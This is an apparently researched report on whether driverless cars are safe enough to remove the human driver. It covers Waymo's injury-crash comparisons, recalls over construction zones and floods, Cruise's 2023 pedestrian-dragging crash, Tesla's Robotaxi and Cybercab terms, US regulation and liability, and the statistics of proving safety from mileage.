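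The choice of human benchmark affects the results more than most summaries suggest. For San Francisco, Waymo's researchers use a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study uses 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's method is better in principle, but its result depends heavily on that weighting. The reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is large with either benchmark, at 90 percent with Waymo's and about 76 percent with the IIHS one.

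Another criticism is that both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo could beat them without matching a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues accept this and argue that both comparisons are legitimate. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if driverless taxis replaced ordinary driving, because that is who would otherwise be driving.

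Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang's study of crash types found that 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. The share was 44 percent among driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the difference. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82 percent. This is strong evidence that the cars do crash less.

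For someone choosing between a taxi and her own car, though, the relevant rate is injury crashes per mile with a rider. If 48 percent of miles are empty, as in California last quarter, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles driven become about 1.3 per million miles with a rider. That is about 66 percent below the human rate of 3.77, compared with 82 percent when empty miles are counted.

Nobody can yet say much about deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so about six would be expected over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in two or three, the difference could easily be luck. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately and includes them with serious injuries. Its total of three for the combined category is encouraging, since whatever prevents serious injuries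 should prevent many deaths too, but it is indirect evidence.

The comparisons also don't cover roads that Waymo's cars have barely used. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. They have driven little in snow, and Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Predicting how safe the cars will be in a new city involves some guesswork even if its streets are similar. Jang's insurance paper used 648 Waymo crashes in four cities to estimate how much weight an insurer should give to a city's own record, from 0 (use only the average across cities) to 1 (use only the city's record). The estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so the model relied more on the average than on any one city's record, even though Waymo's cars had driven 116 million miles in those cities.

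### Roadworks, floods and recalls

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and had to withdraw them six months later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the incidents. On April 11 one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. Waymo restricted its freeway driving there until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where crews were working. In some cases the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. One passenger said her car sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

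Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may have entered one. Every affected car had it by June 29. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25, but without passengers. Waymo reopened freeway routes to the public in Phoenix on July 29, after a gap of more than two months, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported. Waymo's fix for freeways was not ready when it issued the larger recall in November.

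Waymo told Fox Business that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). Thirteen failures in five weeks is therefore a tiny fraction, though most of those zones were presumably on ordinary streets, where a mistake is less dangerous. The clustering of the failures is more worrying. Human drivers make different mistakes, but all of Waymo's cars run similar software, so if one car mishandles an unusual road layout, others probably will too.

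In Waymo's other recalls, too, its cars mishandled an unusual situation several times and then received new software. Earlier recalls involved a pickup truck under tow, utility poles, gates and chains, and stopped school buses. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they could drive into flooded roads, and it paused its service in Atlanta after flash floods there. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

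A driverless car that stops safely can still disrupt traffic. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service.

### Cruise

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors and was Waymo's main American rival, did not survive its worst failure. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and made the car pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, according to *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*.

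The harm in that second part came from the fallback itself. An attentive human driver would probably have got out to look.

Cruise made matters worse by not telling regulators plainly about the dragging. California suspended its permits within weeks, the company stopped all driverless operation that month, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxis in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues judged that 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes were serious enough to report to the police. Because Cruise did not publish its mileage in the same way as Waymo, they could not say whether it crashed more often.

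### Other fleets

The other large driverless services are Chinese. The search company Baidu runs Apollo Go, which gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and passed 250,000 a week that October. Pony.ai had 961 taxis in November 2025 and was aiming for more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide had about 750 in October 2025, and that autumn it won a permit for driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi. These numbers are a year old, and the fleet totals for Pony.ai and WeRide do not show how many cars ran without a safety monitor. The figures are good evidence that driverless taxis can operate in large numbers outside America, but weak evidence of how safe they are, because none of the three companies has published crash and mileage records as detailed as Waymo's.

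Zoox, which Amazon owns, uses a boxy vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. It began carrying the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, with about 50 vehicles split between that city and San Francisco. It joined the Uber app in Las Vegas in November 2026.

Motional, which Hyundai controls, started driverless rides through Uber in Las Vegas on December 2, 2026 (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). Its cars had been on the app since March with a person behind the wheel. They serve the Strip, downtown and a shopping district, but not yet the airport (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas*, 2026). Riders may get one when they order an ordinary Uber and can ask for a human driver instead. Neither company has disclosed the size of the fleet, which TechCrunch reported would start small. Motional nearly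 closed in 2024, so its return is a sign of renewed confidence among investors, but a few days of rides are too few to establish a safety record.

### The fleets against the four tests

Driverless taxis pass the first test for consumer vehicle scale because no person is responsible for the driving while the system is on. Waymo's remote staff advise its cars but do not steer them, and an outside audit found that this arrangement followed industry practice.

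Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to establish that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but not enough to judge their record on deaths or on freeways. A small fleet can build up this many miles because taxis work all day. In California, a little over 2,100 cars drove 33.3 million miles in one quarter, a rate of roughly 60,000 miles a year per car, about five times what a private car covers.

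Driverless taxi fleets have far fewer than the 100,000 cars that the test requires. Waymo has 4,000, or 4 percent of that number, and will have a fifth of it if it reaches its goal for the end of 2027.

Driverless taxis fail the ownership test because companies own the cars and decide where they go. In May, Waymo was able to take every car off the freeway overnight, keep them off until it had a remedy, and install the new software across the fleet in two weeks without asking anyone's permission. If commuters had owned those 3,871 cars, they would have had to drive themselves to work on the freeway for most of the summer.

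## Can people buy a car that drives itself without supervision?

As of early December 2026, nobody could buy a car that drives itself without supervision. Tesla had invited some customers to order a two-seat car with no steering wheel but had not yet delivered one. The other cars on sale needed a person ready to drive, and Tesla's rivals had announced plans for driverless cars but had not sold any.

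Tesla is the closest because it sells cars to private buyers and also runs driverless taxis, with versions of the same software in both.

### Tesla's taxi service

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y SUVs. A safety monitor rode in the front of each, so those rides fail the first test. Tesla began slowly removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. By late July customers had ridden 2.5 million paid miles, only 380,000 of them without a monitor, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. By August 20 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

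The service also spread more slowly than Tesla had planned. In January the company told investors it would reach seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June. It reached Dallas, Houston and Miami in time, opened in Tampa and Orlando three weeks late, and did not open in Phoenix or Las Vegas. Outside Austin and Dallas the cars mostly kept to quieter neighbourhoods away from the city centres. Reuters reporters who tried the service in Dallas and Houston waited a long time and sometimes found no car. On the July earnings call an analyst asked why Tesla still had dozens of cars rather than hundreds.

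Tesla's Robotaxi fleet now has hundreds of cars, and probably more than a thousand. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* puts it at over 1,300, a figure from a website that relies on crowd-sourced and public data. The service covers eight cities in Texas and Florida. According to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队里程破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), the Austin zone grew by 56 percent in early December to 689 square miles.

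Tesla's driverless mileage is harder to establish. The company gave a total of 380,000 miles in July. In early September, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported 1 million. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla that draws on federal crash reports, puts the total at nearly 2 million by the end of that month. On December 2, Tesla posted on X that its taxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles.

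Tesla did not explain whether the 10 million includes miles with monitors aboard or test drives from before paid rides began. Among Chinese news reports, IT之家 called it the fleet's total mileage, while 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) called it driverless mileage and credited a Tesla safety report. To add 8 million driverless miles in two months, 1,300 cars would have to average about 100 miles a day each. That is possible, since Waymo's cars in California average about 170. But customers had ridden at least 2.1 million miles with monitors by July, and if Tesla counted those, the driverless total is below 8 million. September's total is the last one that clearly refers to driverless miles.

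Motorhead counted 24 crashes in federal reports over those nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million miles. That is twice the rate of 6.0 per million miles that Waymo reported in California last quarter, though 24 crashes is a small sample and many of them were probably trivial. Fortune (2026) described an early crash in which one of the service's cars backed into a pole or tree at 1 mile an hour. Fortune also reported Electrek's estimate that Tesla's taxis were crashing nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do, but minor crashes like that one inflate the estimate.

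Injuries are a better measure, but there are few. At least one of the 24 crashes put someone in hospital. Human drivers would have about seven or eight injury crashes over 2 million miles, at the rate Waymo uses for its own cities. Tesla's zones are mostly quieter, so a fair comparison may be only two or three, and a difference that small is hardly evidence of anything. Tesla's safety report, according to 财闻, claims that the service caused no injuries and set off no airbags between January 22 and October 18. That is consistent with the hospital case if another driver caused the crash.

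Motorhead also found five crashes in which a Tesla employee was driving the taxi remotely, two of them before January 22. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the employee took over. Remote driving doesn't rule out Level 4 if the car had already made itself safe. But more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox include no case of a remote employee driving, so Tesla seems to depend on remote driving in situations that its rivals handle with remote advice.

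### The Cybercab

Tesla designed the Cybercab to be a taxi. It has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla has been building it in Texas since April 2026. Paid rides began in Austin on September 3 and in Dallas in November, and Tesla has scheduled them to begin in Miami on December 10.

*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the first two months of service. Four of them happened in driverless service at about 5 miles an hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that injured people happened in faster tests with a driver aboard, so they are weak evidence about the taxis that customers ride in.

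In November Tesla invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990. Potter describes the offer in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*. Buyers pay a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit and, after the first month, a $299 monthly subscription, without which the car won't drive. The car and subscription together cost about $65,600 over ten years. The subscription costs three times as much as FSD, but it also covers roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires.

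The car works only inside the Robotaxi zones, which Tesla can redraw. A buyer in Austin could commute across the city in it but couldn't take it to visit her sister in Houston, because the road between the cities lies outside the zones and she couldn't drive the car herself. Wendling had doubted that a car that drove itself in only one mapped area would make business sense, even if a person could drive it everywhere else.

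Muller (2026) obtained the Cybercab's initial sales agreement and describes it in *Tesla's Cybercab*. Owners who sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission face a penalty of at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. Owners generally can't lend it to anyone unless they ride along, although Tesla can make exceptions through its app. They also need Tesla's permission to carry passengers or make deliveries for money. *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* (Pappas, 2026) reports that at the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said he wanted people to share in the income from a driverless fleet but gave no date.

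Under these terms, an owner can't hire the car out overnight, and Tesla decides whether she can send it alone to collect her daughter. So the Cybercab meets only half of the ownership test, because private owners would buy it but Tesla would decide many of its trips.

At the same meeting Musk said that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs in December. He also said that the software an owner would need to rescue a stuck car was unfinished but should arrive in "a week or two", as Levin reported in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. The next day Pappas still said that Tesla wanted to make the first deliveries before the month ended. Musk expects wider sales in 2027, but even then private buyers may get only a small share. In October Musk said that Tesla would own most Cybercabs and that the first customers would be more or less beta testers, according to Hogan in *'End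 Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*.

### Teslas that people already own

Teslas already on the road could matter far more than the Cybercab. About 1.74 million customers have FSD, and if Tesla let a tenth of them stop supervising, it would pass the 100,000 mark without building another car. Those cars also have steering wheels, so an owner could sleep while the car was inside a zone and drive the rest of the trip.

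Tesla's latest target for selling cars that drive themselves without supervision is the second quarter of 2027. Dow (2026) notes in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that every year for a decade, the company had promised this for the end of the following year. Electrek has reported that the feature would at first work only in the Robotaxi zones. Musk's broader aim for 2027 is for Teslas to drive themselves everywhere, according to *Musk*, an article in the German motor trade publication Autohaus.

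Many Teslas may never be able to drive without supervision. From 2019 until about 2023, Tesla fitted its cars with a computer called Hardware 3 (HW3), which is less powerful than its successor. In January 2025, Musk acknowledged that Tesla would have to replace the computer for HW3 owners who had bought FSD. Shareholders asked about the upgrade in October 2026, and their question was among the five most popular for that quarter's earnings call. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla did not address it. If Tesla has to replace millions of computers by hand, a software update alone won't let those cars drive unsupervised.

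In China, by contrast, Tesla renamed supervised FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" after listing the country in May as a market for it, according to 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*.

### Tensor, Toyota and the Chinese carmakers

Tensor, a small Californian company, has designed a Level 4 car for private owners. The Robocar has 37 cameras, 5 lidars (laser sensors that measure distance) and 11 radars. Its owner can take the controls or summon it from elsewhere. Tensor has had Californian permission to test driverless technology since 2020. In August 2026 it promised deliveries in the second half of the year in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, without naming a price. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня*, notes that Tensor had published no mileage, no record of how often test drivers took over and no safety data. Without those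 numbers, a buyer can infer very little from the list of sensors about how well the car drives.

Waymo has by far the best safety record of any company that might supply private cars. In April 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement with Toyota to develop a new driverless vehicle, and the two companies said they would also explore using Waymo's technology in privately owned cars. They did not name a model or a date. Waymo would have to adapt a system that relies on depots, mapped streets and expensive sensors to cars that people keep at home.

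Chinese carmakers use the term Level 4 more freely. In July 2025 BYD announced that its automated parking had reached that standard, and promised to pay for damage the system caused. This shifts responsibility to the maker, but only for parking. That November XPeng said it would offer private buyers a version of its cars with the same hardware as its planned driverless taxis, but the hardware alone doesn't permit anyone to stop watching the road.

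Here is how the candidates score on the four tests.

| Candidate | Nobody responsible for the driving | Owners buy it and choose their trips | 100,000 in use | Enough driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Robotaxi | Yes, without monitors | No, Tesla owns the cars | No, 1,000 to 1,300 | Not for serious crashes |
| Cybercab in private hands | By design, but nobody has tried it | In part, within Tesla's limits | No, none by December 4 | None |
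| Owners' existing Teslas | No, the owner supervises | Yes | Yes, with FSD | None |
| Tensor Robocar | By design | Planned | No evidence of any | None published |
| Waymo with Toyota | No product yet | No product yet | No | None in private cars |
| Chinese Level 4 claims | Parking only | Yes, for parking | Probably, for parking | None for whole trips |

The combined record of Tesla's taxis and its customers' cars does not show that a privately owned car can drive itself without supervision. Owners have driven billions of miles with FSD, but always with a supervisor, and all the driverless miles were driven by taxis in a fleet that Tesla looks after.

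### What a fleet does for its cars

A taxi company rescues its cars when they get stuck. Tesla's staff currently do this for the Cybercab by driving it remotely, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The owner of an ordinary car would take the wheel, but a Cybercab has no steering wheel. If 100,000 private cars each covered 6,000 driverless miles a year and got stuck once every 1,000 miles, someone would have to rescue about 1,600 cars a day. Tesla could hand the job to owners once its software is ready, but if they had to steer the car from a screen, untrained people would be doing a task in which Tesla's own employees have crashed five times.

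Fleets also clean their cars. Musk told shareholders that people do "unspeakable things" in Cybercabs and that the seats would have to be easy to clean. A private owner has less of this problem while only she and her family use the car, but if Tesla let her hire it out, she would have to deal with the mess that passengers left.

Sensors need regular attention too. A depot worker can clean every camera each night and keep a damaged car off the road, while an owner may leave the cameras dirty or not report a scraped bumper. At Level 2, the driver can notice that the car is driving oddly and take over, but a driverless car has to detect the fault itself. The Cybercab subscription covers a new windshield, but the owner or the car still has to detect the crack and book the repair. NHTSA is concerned that FSD may not detect when glare or dust blinds its cameras, which matters much more once nobody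 is watching the road.

A fleet operator also decides each morning where its cars may go. Tesla has kept that power over the Cybercab through the zones, the limits on lending and the right to disable the car. These controls make the Cybercab safer to sell, because Tesla could withdraw every privately owned one from a flooded district, but an owner may find one morning that she can't take her car to work.

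### Federal and state rules

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for new vehicles, and the states decide who may drive on their roads and on what terms. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards. The federal regulator, NHTSA, doesn't approve models before they go on sale, but it can investigate afterwards and order a recall.

Some federal safety standards assume a human driver. The brake standard, for example, requires a control that the driver works with a foot. In 2022 NHTSA changed its rules on protecting occupants to allow for cars without a steering wheel, but other standards still assumed a driver. A manufacturer whose car doesn't comply can ask for an exemption, which covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year under the law at the start of 2026. In August 2025 NHTSA exempted Zoox's vehicle, which has no steering wheel, for demonstration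 use.

Tesla has instead certified that the Cybercab meets every standard. NHTSA has opened an audit query, a formal request for the evidence behind that certification, and is examining how a car with no brake pedal fits rules written for cars that have one. If the certification stands, federal law doesn't limit sales. If the agency rejects it, Tesla would have to change the car or apply for an exemption. At the exemption's limit of 2,500 cars a year, selling 100,000 would take 40 years. The dispute doesn't affect the Model Y or Tesla's other existing cars, which have the usual controls. Their main legal obstacles are at the state level.

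State rules vary widely. California requires a company to hold a state permit before the public can use its driverless cars, and a separate one to charge for rides. Waymo and Zoox can run paid driverless rides there, but Tesla can't. Texas and Florida require much less, which is presumably a large part of why Tesla's taxis are there. Texas has since tightened its rules with a 2025 law that requires companies to get state authorization to carry passengers or goods without a driver. The law applies to commercial services, so it doesn't cover someone riding to work in their own Cybercab.

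### Who pays after a crash

If a Cybercab runs a red light in Austin while its owner is asleep and hits a cyclist, it is unclear who is legally responsible for the traffic violation. A 2017 Texas law treats "the owner of the automated driving system" as the operator when police decide who broke the traffic rules. Waymo owns both its cars and their software, so it is the operator. A Cybercab buyer owns the car but only subscribes to the software, which Tesla can switch off, so either the buyer or Tesla might count as the system's owner. Florida's law makes the system itself the operator, which doesn't settle who pays a fine or a hospital bill.

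The cyclist's lawyer would probably make claims against everyone involved. Tesla requires Cybercab owners to buy their own insurance, and Muller found it unclear which insurers would cover such a car or how the owner and Tesla would share the blame. The owner's insurer could pay the cyclist and then try to recover the money from Tesla, but it would have to show that the software was defective, using data that Tesla holds. After a crash with a Waymo taxi, the injured person deals with one company, which has a strong reason to fix the fault because it would also pay for the next crash.

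Either carmakers or governments can settle who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot caused while driving, and BYD has done so for parking. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes a company, usually the manufacturer, responsible for how an approved car drives itself, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the system's driving. Under an earlier British law, the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from the manufacturer. Britain had not yet brought the main parts of the 2024 Act into force and was aiming to do so in the second half of 2027.

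## What does it take to remove the driver safely?

Before a company sends out a car with nobody responsible for the driving, it needs good reason to think the software will crash less often than people do, even though somebody was there to correct it for most of its testing. The company also has to replace everything else the driver did, from noticing fog to braking when a computer fails.

### How far supervised software has to improve

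Suppose, for illustration, that a good supervised system needs a safety-critical intervention, in which the driver steps in to avert danger, once every 1,000 miles. That is at least twice the distance that volunteers' logs showed for Tesla's FSD in early 2025. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) gives the American rate for 2013 as 190 per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000. If each intervention prevented a crash that would have been reported to the police, the software without its supervisor would crash 500 times as often as people do. To close that gap, its makers would have to double the distance between interventions nine times (2⁹ is 512), which would take four and a half years at one doubling every six months, or nine years at one a year.

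The true gap may be much smaller, because many interventions don't prevent a crash. The car might have braked a moment later, or the other driver might have swerved. If only one intervention in ten prevented a crash, the gap would be a factor of 50, or fewer than six doublings. People also crash about twice as often per mile on the city streets where Waymo operates as they do nationally, so the gap for a city taxi is one doubling smaller still.

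But the gap may be harder to close than nine doublings suggests, because engineers fix the common faults first. Suppose nine in ten interventions come from a few everyday mistakes, such as misjudged left turns. Once engineers fix those, the system needs an intervention every 10,000 miles. The remaining interventions come from rare events, such as a loose horse or a traffic light lying in the road. If each kind of event happens once in 10 million miles, it takes 1,000 kinds to cause an intervention every 10,000 miles. To reach 500,000 miles between interventions, the software has to handle 980 of them.

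If engineers had to fix those 980 one at a time, the last few doublings would take far longer than the first few. But software that learned a general response, such as slowing down whenever the road ahead looks wrong, might handle hundreds of them at once. Much of the disagreement between Tesla and Waymo is about how much that kind of learning can handle.

For the same reason, it is risky to predict the year in which the car will be safe by extrapolating from past improvement. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that companies can use the trend in driver takeovers to plan their work but shouldn't base safety claims on it. The trend mostly reflects frequent faults, while deaths may come from faults that have not yet appeared in testing.

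### The rule of three

One can directly measure how safe a driverless car is by letting it drive and counting the crashes, but measuring its death rate this way takes an enormous number of miles.

Suppose a car causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *r*, so the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. If the car has driven *n* miles without a death, the 95 percent upper bound on *r* is the rate at which that record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3.0, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

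Kalra and Paddock made this calculation well known for driverless cars. Using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they found that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. It would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, 12.5 years to cover that distance.

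The required distance grows as the human rate falls, and the human rate changes from year to year. It was 1.19 in 2024, which implies about 250 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which implies 272 million. In November, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* announced an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. If the rate stays that low, the requirement rises to 294 million miles.

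Few records stay clean, and each death adds to the distance. The table uses the 2025 human rate.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than human drivers' |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

The mileage needed also depends on the benchmark. The national rate is the number of deaths divided by the miles driven by all vehicles. When two cars collide and one person dies, that adds one death to the rate, but both cars were in a fatal crash. Human drivers in Waymo's cities are in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, and by that standard 135 million miles without one would be enough.

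A short record like that of Tesla's taxis can prove little about deaths. Even if all of the 10 million autonomous miles the company announced in December were driverless and nobody died, the upper bound on the death rate would be 3 per 10 million miles, or 30 per 100 million, about 27 times the human rate. A car five times as deadly as the average human driver would have a better than even chance of covering 10 million miles without killing anyone.

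A few hundred thousand miles are too few to judge safety, even from minor crashes. In July Tesla's AI chief reported "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If "notable" means serious enough to involve the police, human drivers on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities would average one or two such crashes over that distance, and would have none about one time in five.

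Crashes are much more common than deaths, though, so a few million miles are enough to judge crash rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 1.6 million miles with no reported crash, or 3.9 million with no reported injury, would show that driverless cars match the human rates. This is why Waymo's record is convincing for injuries but still inconclusive for deaths.

### What researchers have added since 2016

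Proving that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes longer than proving that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars killed 20 percent fewer people per mile, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with 95 percent confidence. At the rate Waymo drove in the first half of 2026, that would take about 60 years. If driverless cars killed half as many people per mile, the same formula gives about 1.1 billion miles.

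The formula fails for cars that are much safer than people. For an 80 percent reduction in deaths, it requires only about 176 million miles, fewer than even a perfect record requires. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes the problem to the bell curve, which RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all used in their estimates and which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes, the relevant range for any fleet now on the road.

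The rule of three leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road, such as how it did in simulation and how well they checked its backup systems. Zhao and colleagues instead start with how confident an assessor already is that the car meets a safety target, then make the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that belief. If she is 90 percent sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, it must drive 69 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. The requirement rises to 476 million miles if she is only 10 percent sure.

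The 69 million figure is hard to use in practice because it would be difficult to defend 90 percent confidence that any car today is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars have about a twentieth of the serious crashes expected of humans, which is far from a hundredth.

Their result about updates is more useful. Suppose a car has driven those 69 million miles without a death, and its maker then installs new software. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death. If she is only 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million. Moving to a new city raises the same problem. Waymo could drive 19 million miles in about five weeks, but 170 million would take most of a year, and it would probably have changed the software again by then. Jang makes the same point about insurance. Each release suddenly changes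 the risk that an insurer has agreed to cover, whereas the population of human drivers changes slowly.

Waymo's record suggests that its updates have not made its cars much less safe. Jang notes that Waymo's researchers found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over its first 7.1 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Over 271 million miles the reduction was 82 percent, even though the software and the cities had changed a good deal in between.

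The rule of three is also in an international standard, ISO 21448. A test fleet must cover a distance of −ln(α)/*A* without a hazardous event, where *A* is the highest acceptable rate of such events and α is the chance of wrongly passing a system that exceeds it. When α is 5 percent, this is about 3/*A*. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds the condition that the testing must cover the relevant hazards well enough. For example, even a long record without hazardous events in sunny suburbs is weak evidence that a system is safe on icy hills.

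A company can't build a record of driverless trips until it removes the driver, so Kalra and Paddock recommended small pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Starting small limits the harm if the company is wrong about the car's safety. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would have about one chance in ten of killing somebody over a million miles. Even a small pilot puts pedestrians at risk without their consent, so the company needs other reasons to believe the car is safe before the first trip.

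### Replacing the rest of the driver

Besides correcting the steering, a supervising driver notices when the rain becomes too heavy, hears a grinding wheel, and gets out after a bump to check what the car hit. A Level 4 car has to do these jobs itself or rely on someone outside it who isn't driving.

The car must first recognise when it has reached the limits of what it can handle. Some limits are easy to detect, such as the edge of a service area or the hour when service ends. Fog and roadworks are harder, because the car has to judge how thick the fog is or whether a few cones mean a closed lane. Waymo's remedy for its freeway failures was partly to make the car slow down without waiting to be sure. The company also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance and to let remote staff give more help if a car enters them anyway, according to the recall report filed with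 NHTSA.

Too much caution also causes problems. If 4,000 cars each drive 170 miles a day and stop needlessly once every 1,000 miles, the fleet makes about 680 needless stops a day, some of them in busy lanes. Engineers have to choose between missing a few real hazards and blocking traffic over false ones, and they can reduce both errors only by making the car better at telling real hazards from false ones.

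Stopping safely also takes judgement. A hard shoulder is usually a good place to stop, while a railway crossing or the exit of a fire station is a bad one. After a crash, the car has to work out what it hit and whether it is safe to move, which the Cruise taxi in San Francisco failed to do. A stop that is sensible for one car can be a nuisance when hundreds make it at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

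The hardware also needs backups. In an ordinary car, the driver can press the brake pedal if the power assistance fails, and can steer if the driving computer shuts down. A car without a driver needs a second way to brake and steer, with its own power supply and a computer that can stop the car.

Suppose the main computer fails once every million miles. Waymo's fleet drove about 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so it would have about 15 such failures a month. If a second, equally reliable computer takes over for the half mile the car needs to stop, the chance that it also fails in that half mile is one in two million. Both computers would fail during the same stop once every two trillion miles.

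A second computer adds almost no protection if the same problem can disable both. A flooded compartment, a failed power cable that they share or a bug in both computers could do this. Engineers therefore try to give backups separate wiring and power, and sometimes different software.

The same reasoning applies to sensors. Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar, which fail in different conditions. Radar can measure speed through heavy rain, fog or dust that blinds a camera. Tesla uses only cameras, so an overlapping camera can cover for a broken one, but fog affects them all. Using only cameras saves money, and people also drive by sight, but people can tell when they can't see. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD can reliably do the same in poor visibility.

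A company can also put a check between the planning software and the wheels. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that compares every path the main software proposes with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break them or risk a collision. Zhao and colleagues had in mind a simpler check, such as a subsystem that only stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods because it doesn't depend on machine learning. Waymo's checker uses AI, so it probably catches more kinds of mistake, but it is harder to prove correct.

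### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with a broad claim, such as that the car can safely carry passengers on Phoenix freeways at night, and breaks this into narrower claims that engineers can test. For example, they might support the claim that the car recognises a closed lane in time to avoid it with track tests, simulation results and a procedure for loading planned closures into the map. If a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong, the structure should show which claims depend on it.

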